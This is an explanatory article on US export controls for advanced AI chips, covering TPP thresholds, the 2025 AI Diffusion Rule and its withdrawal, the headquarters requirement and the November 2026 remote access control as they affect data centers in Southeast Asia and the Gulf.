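# US export controls on advanced AI chips and their effect on data centers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East

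## AI chips, export licences and rented computing power

United States export controls require a government licence before advanced AI chips can go to China and a number of other countries. An advanced AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models that is powerful enough to fall under these controls. The best-known examples are the H100 and the newer GB300, both from the American company Nvidia. The US government introduced the controls in October 2022 to keep large-scale AI computing power from Chinese developers, and so from China's armed forces.

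The controls matter to Southeast Asia and the Middle East because a Chinese company can use chips located outside China. Data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and the Gulf states buy these chips, and customers in other countries can rent time on them. The US government has changed the rules for these countries several times, most recently with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

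### What the chips do

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Numbers inside the model, called model weights, determine how heavily each operation counts. A new model's output is useless until training adjusts the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, describes this process in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Developers feed the model large quantities of data while an algorithm repeatedly measures the quality of the output and adjusts the weights until the output is good.

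Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, across very large grids of numbers. An AI chip does many of these calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 has 528 small units, called Tensor Cores, that specialise in them and work in parallel (Nvidia, 2022). At 16-bit precision, where each number takes up 16 binary digits, the chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second.

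A single chip is far too slow to train a large model. Training a large model of recent years could plausibly need 10^25 operations. One H100 running at its full rated speed would take 10^10 seconds, or a little over 300 years. Ten thousand of them would take about twelve days at that speed, but real clusters run well below it, so the training would take some weeks.

Memory is a second reason for using many chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. That is more than four H100s can store, and training data and intermediate results need further space. Developers therefore split a model across chips, which must constantly exchange results. Nvidia's fastest links move 900 gigabytes per second to and from each H100 and can join up to 256 of them; larger clusters add a slower network on top. Chips in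 different countries would sit idle much of the time, waiting for data, so developers prefer to put them in one data center. When Nvidia projected the H100's performance in 2022, it assumed clusters of up to 16,000 chips for GPT-3.

Few developers own all the chips they use. A cloud provider buys and houses the chips and supplies the electricity and cooling. The customer signs a contract, uploads its program and data over the internet, and starts the training run. When the run ends, the customer downloads the finished weights, which are an ordinary computer file. It can do all this from another country without ever possessing a chip, an arrangement export lawyers call remote access.

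### Licences, and how US law follows a chip

BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, and it specifies the goods, the recipient and the use. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications. The EAR usually set the starting point for that review. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it is expected to refuse unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. Some goods and countries are also covered by a licence exception, a standing permission for any exporter that meets its conditions.

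The EAR cover three kinds of movement:

- An **export** is a shipment out of the United States, for instance a server that goes from California to Singapore.
- A **reexport** is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as when the buyer in Singapore sends the server on to Malaysia.
- A **transfer (in-country)** is a change of user or use inside one foreign country, as when the Malaysian owner sells the server to a neighbour.

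A US licence requirement for AI chips normally applies to exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so the United States claims authority over a chip long after its first sale.

The United States also claims authority over chips that have never entered the country. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 in Taiwan, and a finished chip can go from there to a server factory and then to a data center elsewhere in Asia without crossing the US border. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American equipment and design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip, including those designed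 outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied a version of the rule to AI chips in October 2022 and widened the list of destinations a year later.

### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The formula, from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

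summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each of these as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. "2 × MacTOPS" is therefore the speed that a manufacturer prints on its datasheet, and TPP is that speed times the number of bits. Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

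There is one trap in applying this to the H100. Nvidia's product page gives a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the standard data-center version. The figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic when enough of the weights are zero, and Nvidia's datasheet notes that speeds are half as high without it. The EAR count only the speed without sparsity, 1,979 trillion. Hence

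TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The result at 16 bits is the same, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

The main control threshold is a TPP of 4,800. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times that, and the A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, is just over the threshold at 4,992. The control also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a manufacturer could stay below 4,800 by splitting an equally advanced design into smaller chips. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19. Some weaker data-center chips also need a licence, on easier terms.

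The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures a data center's computing power by adding up the total processing performance (TPP) of all its chips. A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100s has a combined TPP of about 15.8 million.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

Whether a chip above the threshold needs a licence depends on its destination, and the EAR sort countries into Country Groups for this purpose. *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*, by the training provider Learn Export Compliance, explains that exporters mostly use the groups to check whether a licence exception is available. The chip rules also use them to define which destinations require a licence. Group A:5 contains close partners such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and A:6 a second tier of friendly destinations. D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, D:4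 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. A country can be in several groups at once. Group B includes most of the world and carries some benefits of its own.

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022 and aimed them only at China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required licences for advanced AI chips and computers that contain them, and separately controlled goods for supercomputers in China. It also restricted the equipment that Chinese factories would need to make such chips. BIS justified the controls by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology supports the armed forces. It argued that AI models trained on these chips could help to design weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and extend mass surveillance.

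A year later BIS replaced the original performance test with the TPP and density thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more countries. From 17 November 2023 it covered every country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. BIS said it made this change because of the risk of diversion from the added countries to China. Diversion is the passing of a legally exported chip to a person, place or use that the export rules forbid. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau and a presumption of approval for the others. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) put the number of embargoed countries at 22. The rule also introduced the headquarters requirement, under which a company based in China or another listed country needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*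 (2026), BIS moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The table groups the relevant countries according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pt. 740, Supp. No. 1* (2024), which lists the country groups as of 1 January 2024. It omits groups irrelevant to chips and applies to buyers with no parent company in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

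| Country | Country Groups | Licence for an H100 | Review of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia | B | Not required | |
| Singapore | A:6, B | Not required | |
| Vietnam, Laos | D:1 | Required | Presumption of approval |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | B, D:4 | Required | Presumption of approval |
| Cambodia, Burma (Myanmar) | D:1, D:5 | Required | Presumption of denial |
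| China | D:1, D:4, D:5 | Required | Presumption of denial |

The United Arab Emirates moved to A:5 in July 2026, on special terms. After that change, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* still listed Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Saudi Arabia in the same country groups as in 2024.

Licensing rules differed sharply between the two regions. A company that wanted H100s for a data center in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh had to apply to BIS, which could refuse, delay or attach conditions. For a data center in Malaysia, a company could order the same chips without a licence if it had no Chinese parent and did not intend to pass them on. The US had based its country groups on older concerns about missiles and embargoes, without considering rented computing power.

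### Why chips outside China stayed within reach

In the first year of the controls, a Chinese company could easily get around the ban on shipments to China by buying chips through a subsidiary in a country that the rules did not cover. In its 2025 rule, BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had done this in a range of places. The headquarters requirement then made such purchases subject to a licence, though sellers still had to find out who controlled the buyer.

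BIS regarded renting out computing power as a service rather than an export, as long as the customer received no hardware, controlled software or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley traces this position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed this in 2014.

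Together with the 2023 map, this gave China a lawful route to computing power that it could not import. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy 1,000 H100s without a licence and install them near Kuala Lumpur. A developer in Beijing could then rent all of them, train a model and download the weights. Shipping even one of those chips to Beijing without a licence would have broken US law. For training a model, renting the chips is nearly equivalent to having them in Beijing, apart from the rent and the risk that the provider cuts off access. BIS responded to the rental route with the remote access control of November 2026, which applies where a data center supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese and other listed companies.

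Until that month, BIS enforced licence requirements for essentially the same countries as in 2023. As late as July 2026, Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) advised that destinations outside country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 could generally receive advanced AI chips without a licence, subject to restrictions on particular users and uses. The written regulations were by then much stricter and included a worldwide licence requirement. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS was enforcing this requirement only for countries in those three groups and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The part that BIS was not enforcing dated from January 2025.

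## The worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 and its withdrawal

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden's presidency ended. It required a licence worldwide for every export, reexport or in-country transfer of an advanced AI chip, but allowed most orders through exceptions and quotas. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS removed most of it from the regulations. No one ever had to comply with the quotas, but two of the rule's provisions are still in force.

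### Three classes of country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew up a new list of trusted destinations for the rule instead of using the existing Country Groups. The list included the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Under the bureau's criteria, a destination's government had to have measures against diversion, and local conditions had to encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies.

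BIS kept its strict rules for China, the other D:5 countries and Macau. Every remaining country could receive limited quantities of advanced AI chips. Industry documents call the trusted countries Tier 1, the capped countries Tier 2 and the embargoed ones Tier 3.

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were all capped countries. This was a large change for the four in Southeast Asia, where most buyers had not needed a licence before. The two Gulf states already needed licences, but now faced a published ceiling above which BIS would refuse them. Singapore had the same terms as Saudi Arabia, although it belonged to the friendly group A:6.

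The rule's restrictions depended on where a buyer was headquartered as well as where it was located. A Singaporean company with a data center in Tokyo could not use the exception for trusted countries, because Singapore was subject to a cap.

### How an order would have gone through

A German cloud company ordering 20,000 H100s for a data center in Frankfurt would have needed no licence, only a certificate, signed once. The company would have promised not to pass the chips to anyone from outside the trusted countries or use them in ways the EAR forbid. It would also have promised not to rent such outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models, which BIS defined as those trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS could permit exceptions to all of these promises. Once a buyer's chips reached a combined TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to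 send the certificate to BIS, so BIS would have learned of the Frankfurt order. The promise about renting was an early restriction on remote access, and it applied equally to customers from Malaysia and China.

A bank in Jakarta that wanted 500 H100s would have used the small-order exception. Any buyer outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and without a parent company there, could receive chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million per calendar year:

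26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 H100s

The limit applied to everything the buyer received in the year from all sellers. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and collect a statement that the order would not take the buyer over the limit. It had to send that statement to BIS within 30 days after the shipment. Shipments above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, required a separate notice. The bank's 500 chips come to 7.9 million TPP, so the seller would have had to notify BIS but would not have needed its approval.

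BIS described the quantity as well below what is needed to train the most advanced models. Even at their full rated speed, 1,700 H100s would take almost two years to perform 10^26 operations. Training a model with a tenth as many operations would take them about 68 days at that speed, or longer in practice, so the exception still allowed substantial training runs.

The more generous of the two options for larger buyers was to become a validated end user, an operator that BIS had vetted in advance. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the January 2025 rule split it into two types.

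A *universal* validated operator had to have its headquarters in a trusted country. After a single approval, it could build data centers anywhere except the D:5 countries and Macau, with 180 days' notice for each new site. It could have no more than 25% of its computing power outside the trusted countries and no more than 7% in any one capped country. An American operator also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 across all capped countries. Placing the full 250,000 would have required at least four countries.

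A *national* validated operator could come from any country outside Country Group D:5 and Macau, so this was the route for a Malaysian or Emirati company. BIS approved each operator for particular sites and set a ceiling for each company in each country. The ceiling was set at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) for the first quarter of 2025, rising to 1.58 billion (100,000) by the end of that year, 4.27 billion (270,000) by the end of 2026 and 5.06 billion (320,000) in 2027. BIS set these ceilings about twelve months behind its estimate of the cluster needed to train the most advanced models.

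Both kinds of operator had to meet security requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists checks on ownership, staff and supply chains, AI-specific cybersecurity measures, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard security level for cloud services. Applicants also had to disclose their dealings with governments and armed forces in the embargoed countries. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed the status.

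Everyone else had to apply for an ordinary licence, and these licences counted against a national allocation. Each capped country had 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

BIS would presume approval until it had licensed that amount for the country, and refuse applications after that. It could as much as double the allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, if the country's government gave assurances about protecting the chips. Applicants had to attach a purchase order or firm contract for the actual quantity, and a licence normally lapsed after a year. Chips that failed or left the country no longer counted toward the allocation.

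For a buyer in a capped country such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, the possibilities were these:

| Route | Who could use it | Ceiling in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer with no parent in a D:5 country or Macau | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 a year |
| National validated operator | Vetted companies from any country outside D:5 and Macau | 633 million, rising to 5.06 billion, per company per country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
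| Universal validated operator | Vetted companies from trusted countries | 7% of the company's total in one capped country | Depends on the company |
| Ordinary licence | All other buyers | 790 million per country, 2025–27 | 50,000 |

The ceilings are all close to round numbers of H100s, which suggests that BIS chose them as chip counts and then converted them to TPP.

The national allocation, the best-known number in the rule, covered only part of the computing power a country could acquire, because chips that went to validated operators did not count against it. A country with five national validated operators could have held 1.6 million H100s through them by 2027, in addition to the 50,000 allowed under ordinary licences and any that American cloud companies brought in. In practice, the limit on Malaysia or the Emirates would have been how many operators BIS was willing to validate, and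 how quickly.

The rule also included an exception for manufacturing, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). It allowed private companies outside the embargoed countries to receive chips without a licence in order to develop, produce or store them. These shipments did not count against the national allocation, provided that the finished goods went to customers outside the D:5 countries and Macau. BIS wanted to avoid disrupting supply chains that run through several countries.

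The rule also introduced the first licence requirement for model weights. It covered unpublished weights from training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and BIS would presume denial for destinations outside the trusted list. Companies from trusted countries could still store their own weights in a capped country under specified security measures. An American developer could thus have served customers from a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, while a Malaysian company could not easily have obtained a copy of the same model. BIS exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits then outweighed their risks.

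### Why BIS capped countries that were not adversaries

BIS based the controls of 2022 and 2023 on a finding that even small numbers of advanced AI chips could help hostile armed forces and intelligence services. That finding gave no reason to limit exports to Poland or Malaysia. For the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS added a second concern, about anyone holding very large numbers of chips.

BIS based the rule on the premise that only large clusters can train the most capable models. It expected the next generation of these models to make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons and to mount cyberattacks. A thief can copy a trained model's weights and send them anywhere, and no government can recall them. On this reasoning, a large cluster abroad is a risk even when its owner and host government are honest, because outsiders may steal the weights or divert the chips. BIS held that some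 risk remained even with a vetted buyer in an allied country with good export controls.

BIS accepted that the world would not get the full benefit of AI unless foreign companies had large quantities of chips, and that American developers might need clusters abroad. The quotas were a compromise under which buyers in capped countries would have enough chips for any model short of the most advanced, and the largest clusters would be built where BIS thought theft and diversion least likely. BIS also wanted time to study each generation of models before the means to build it spread. It would learn from the licenses where the chips were, and the low national allocation would push data center operators to accept its security conditions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records the official aim as a "trusted technology ecosystem".

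These reasons do not all support the same policy. The risk of diversion to China is a reason to check buyers, which a licence requirement could have done without any ceiling. The ceilings depend on two further claims, that it is worth keeping everyone else about a year behind the United States and that limiting the number of chips is a good way to do so. BIS called the amount of computation a proxy for a model's abilities and expected that better measures might emerge.

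### The chip industry's objections

The most comprehensive criticism came from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the American chip industry by revenue. It filed its comments on 15 April 2025, a month early, so that the new administration could act before the compliance date. It called the rule "poorly calibrated" and asked for a rethink. BIS never answered the comments point by point, but it had already addressed several of them in the rule's explanatory text and accompanying guidance.

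The association first objected that the Biden administration had written a new system of worldwide controls and sent it for publication in its last days without formally consulting the industry. BIS pointed to a year of study with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, and had delayed compliance for 120 days so that companies could comment. The delay was a limited concession, because the comment period ended on the day companies had to start complying. Biden officials also told reporters that they had consulted Donald Trump's incoming team, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

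BIS maintained that the rule dealt only with "the starkest risks" at the frontier and left the vast majority of AI technology alone. The association called this "simply incorrect" and argued that the licence requirement applied to mainstream and older products, including hardware for gaming, education and farming, whatever their use or the size of the cluster. BIS had widened an existing exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centers could go to any country outside D:5 and Macau without a licence. This exception covered the gaming example fairly well, but it did not help a company that bought a moderate number of data center chips for ordinary work each year and outgrew the small-order limit.

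The association also objected to the country list. It wanted BIS to use the established groups A:5 and A:6, and it found the treatment of NATO members such as Poland and Czechia inexplicable. It counted more than twenty allies outside the trusted list, though the number is 19 based on NATO's current membership of 32. BIS's two criteria explain in general terms how it chose countries, but not why Spain met them and Portugal did not.

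The association also criticised the uniform allocations, which would have given India and Luxembourg 790 million TPP each despite their enormous differences in population and need. It expected companies to apply early and for more than they needed, partly to shut out competitors, and warned that one large cloud company could use up a whole country's allocation. BIS had foreseen some of this. The purchase-order requirement and the one-year limit on licences would have made hoarding harder, but an order could be conditional on the licence, so a speculative applicant would have risked little. A large cloud company's chips would no longer have counted against the national allocation once it became a validated operator.

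That answer raises the association's next objection, which seems to me its strongest given the rule's numbers. If validated operators are exempt from the national allocation and everyone else has to share it, the rule favors companies that can afford an intensive application and federal-grade security. The association predicted that a few large cloud providers would form a global oligopoly and that smaller American ones would suffer. BIS could reply that national status was open to companies from almost anywhere, with room for 320,000 H100s each by 2027. Whether that would have kept the market open depended on how BIS handled the applications, and the association doubted that an agency facing staff cuts could run the system at all.

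The small-order limit was fixed in TPP, so it would cover fewer chips as chips became more powerful. The TPP of some association members' products had risen almost fourfold in two years, and those members expected it to double or triple again. The limit of 26.9 million TPP covered about 1,700 H100s, but would cover only about 425 chips four times as powerful. BIS planned to review the national and company allocations every year but set no such schedule for the small-order limit.

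Manufacturers feared that BIS would count the same computing power several times. A chip may cross several borders as a wafer, a packaged part and a finished server, and under a separate rule of January 2025, factories had to presume that many unfinished chips were advanced AI chips. The association reasoned that a country with large packaging plants could use up its allocation without gaining a data center. The manufacturing exception met much of this objection because shipments under it did not count toward the allocation. But the exception did not cover repair and refurbishment, and the association wanted it broadened. The association also argued that the limits would drive buyers to foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones.

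### From non-enforcement to formal rescission

On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, whose policies it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The department promised to rescind the rule formally and to replace it at a later date. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that the department also issued guidance the same day, including a warning that using certain Chinese AI chips, among them Huawei's Ascend models, risked breaking US export law. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) interpreted the change as a move from broad licensing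 to narrower controls based on risk.

The announcement did not itself repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. The wording was also ambiguous, since the web version described the rescission as "announced" and the PDF described it as "initiated". Companies had to work out which parts of the written rules still mattered. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement to a different section of the EAR, so exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed with the rest of the rule, and BIS had to confirm that it still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026).

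In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the Commerce Department should have submitted its announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses before the rule can take effect, and Congress then has a limited time to strike it down. The department replied that its announcement, a press release, was only a first step toward a new regulation and so was not a rule.

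GAO published its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, on 12 May 2026. It agreed that the planned rescission was incomplete and not yet open to review. However, it found that the order to stop enforcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted, because the order applied to every exporter, was forward-looking and was final, with no further draft or consultation to come. The decision did not reinstate the quotas. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it left companies to weigh the risks of complying or not complying for themselves.

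The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the uncertainty with a new rule in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and stated that BIS had never enforced it. The new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, some of the licence exceptions and the control on model weights. It restored the older licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 to the written regulations, and added differently designed licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

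BIS kept the manufacturing exception, so companies can still move chips between qualifying factories without a licence. It also kept the AI Diffusion Rule's extension of the foreign direct product rule, as Morrison Foerster point out. Until 2025, the version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips covered foreign-made chips only if they were going to certain destinations or to companies with parents in China or other listed countries. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced the list of destinations with "worldwide". An H100 that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore falls under the EAR wherever it goes, even if it needs no licence, and BIS can add a licence requirement for another country without first extending its authority over the chips.

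## Controls on Chinese companies that use chips outside China

Two US controls apply to Chinese companies that want computing power from data centers abroad. The headquarters requirement, which dates from November 2023, restricts the chips they can buy, and the remote access control, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts the computing power they can rent. In both cases, the licence requirement mainly burdens the seller of the chips or the operator of the data center. These sellers and operators need a continuing supply of American chips, so BIS has more influence over them than over a developer in Beijing.

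### Buying chips through a subsidiary

The headquarters requirement applies to a buyer if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. For example, if a firm headquartered in Shenzhen owns a Singapore holding company that owns a data center operator in Malaysia, a supplier needs a licence to sell that operator even one H100. Until November 2026, a supplier could sell the same chip to a Malaysian-owned operator without a licence.

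US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster points out, so the requirement also applies to companies with a parent there. Burma is also in D:5, so the requirement covers a Burmese company's subsidiary in Thailand too. A minority shareholder in Shanghai does not by itself bring a company under the requirement, which depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

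BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) sets out the requirement's legal history. In 2023, BIS wrote the requirement as a restriction on a type of buyer, in section 744.23 of the EAR. It covered both the chips above the main thresholds and the weaker data-center chips that need a licence on easier terms. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the more powerful chips to section 742.6 and merged it into the new worldwide licence requirement. Because every buyer abroad would now need a licence or an exception for those chips, the rules no longer needed a separate provision for buyers such as a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia.

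Exporters could interpret the non-enforcement announcement of May 2025 in two ways. BIS might have stopped enforcing the entire worldwide requirement, including the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips. Or it might have stopped enforcing only what the January 2025 rule added, in which case the headquarters requirement was still in force because it predated that rule.

Under the first interpretation, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could lawfully order H100s or GB300s in the following year as freely as a Malaysian-owned company. Under the second, it could buy only chips too weak to be controlled, unless the seller had a licence or could use one of a few licence exceptions. The first interpretation had an odd result, which counts against it. The licence requirement for weaker controlled chips had stayed in its old place in the regulations, so a seller would have needed a licence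 to supply the subsidiary with one of those chips but not with an H100. A seller who read only the May 2025 announcement might not have noticed this.

On 31 May 2026, BIS stated that the licence requirement applied in every country outside the United States and that its non-enforcement policy had never covered companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The legal commentary *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) concluded that this resolved an ambiguity left by the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule.

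Because BIS presented its answer as a clarification, it also applied to past sales. A company that had sold GB300s to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia in late 2025 without a licence had, in BIS's view, broken the law. The guidance refers such companies to the voluntary self-disclosure procedure, in which a company reports its own possible violation and may receive a lower penalty. BIS did not estimate how many chips companies had sold this way.

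Under a general prohibition in the EAR, no one may use, store, service or dispose of an item they know was exported illegally. Applied strictly to chips already in place, this rule could have forced a Chinese-owned data center to switch off its machines and its suppliers to stop repairing them. BIS avoided this by stating that the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips.

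This concession applied only "until further notice", and BIS did not define a bona fide operator or address replacement chips. A new chip sent to replace a failed one is a new export, so it would presumably need a licence even if repairing the old one did not. An operator could therefore keep running its existing chips but could not count on getting more.

### Why renting was outside the rules

The subsidiary could also rent computing capacity, because an advisory opinion of 13 January 2009 had put such rentals outside the EAR. In that letter, which answered a company's questions about "grid" and "cloud" computing, BIS (2009) reasoned that the provider did not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user.

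BIS also wrote in the letter that it would not normally regard the provider as the exporter if a customer exported the results of a calculation, and that the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. However, sending controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to the customer was still an export. A US person also needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly help to develop missiles in a D:4 country, such as China, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

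One of the company's questions was whether conditions on an exported computer still applied when its owner used it to provide a service outside the EAR, an issue that came up again in 2026. Some exporters had shipped computers under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. BIS held that this condition still applied, which meant it could restrict a service indirectly through conditions on the machine. But it dropped the restriction for cloud systems that spread work over many computers, where nobody could tell which machine a particular user was on.

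BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), issued on 13 November, confirmed the agency's general position for software that customers used on a provider's server without downloading it. It again concluded that no software was exported, because the foreign user sent data to the server and received only processed data back. There could still be an export of technology. DeButts (2014) described this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the explanation of how companies could lawfully offer them across borders.

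The opinions dealt with ordinary commercial computing and were written well before anyone trained large language models. A developer that rents thousands of chips for three months to train a model is in the same legal position as one that rents a server to store its accounts, because the hardware stays where it is in both cases. The 2009 opinion set no size above which its answer would change.

BIS partly changed this position in May 2025. On the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also warned that existing rules could require a licence when a supplier knew that a cloud provider would use chips to train models for Chinese companies for use in weapons or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial renting, and a supplier would rarely know that a customer's model was meant for the military.

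### How the new rule applies to a rental contract

In November 2026, BIS used the method from the 2009 letter and restricted what the owner of a chip may do with it. It did not change its definition of an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows the earlier opinions considerably but does not, on its face, wholly overturn them.

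The new section 744.24 of the EAR is an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on how the goods will be used. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer an advanced AI chip if it knows the chip will go into a data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement applies wherever the data center is and whoever owns it.

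The EAR treat a change of use as a transfer, and BIS relied on this to control chips that have already been delivered. If an Indonesian operator buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later wants to rent them to a developer in Beijing, it needs a licence first, even though the chips stay in the same racks. Morrison Foerster note that this applies whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale, so a company cannot avoid the control by buying chips second-hand.

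The control depends on chips moving or changing use outside the United States. On that reading, it would not apply to a Chinese company that rents American-owned chips in a Virginia data center, because the chips have never left the country. The concern BIS states in the rule is about overseas data centers.

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the control was meant to bring the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipment, but the two still differ. BIS will decide remote access applications case by case, with no presumption either way. It adopted a presumption of denial for shipments to China in 2023 and kept it for the most powerful chips when it revised the rules in January 2026. On paper, a Chinese developer therefore has a better chance of getting a licence to rent GB300s in Malaysia than to import them.

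The control covers running finished models as well as training them. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to keep listed companies from getting enough computing power for either, because advanced models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule refers to the same advanced AI chips as before as "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips, using the term that an executive order now prescribes for AI. The control also applies to the weaker data-center chips, to computers that contain either kind of chip, and to related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

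### The threshold in chips and racks

A licence is necessary only when the computing power supplied to the listed companies exceeds an aggregate TPP of 12 million. With the H100's TPP of 15,832, this gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can therefore supply 757 H100s without a licence, and the 758th takes it over the threshold by 656 TPP.

Large data centers now use Nvidia's chips in racks that work as a single machine. The GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, each of which Nvidia rates at about 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, without sparsity. Each chip therefore has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, and the rack has about 4.32 million. At 8 or 16 bits, the TPP per chip would be only about 40,000, but the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) use the highest value.

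| System | TPP | Largest number within the threshold | First number above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, single chip | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
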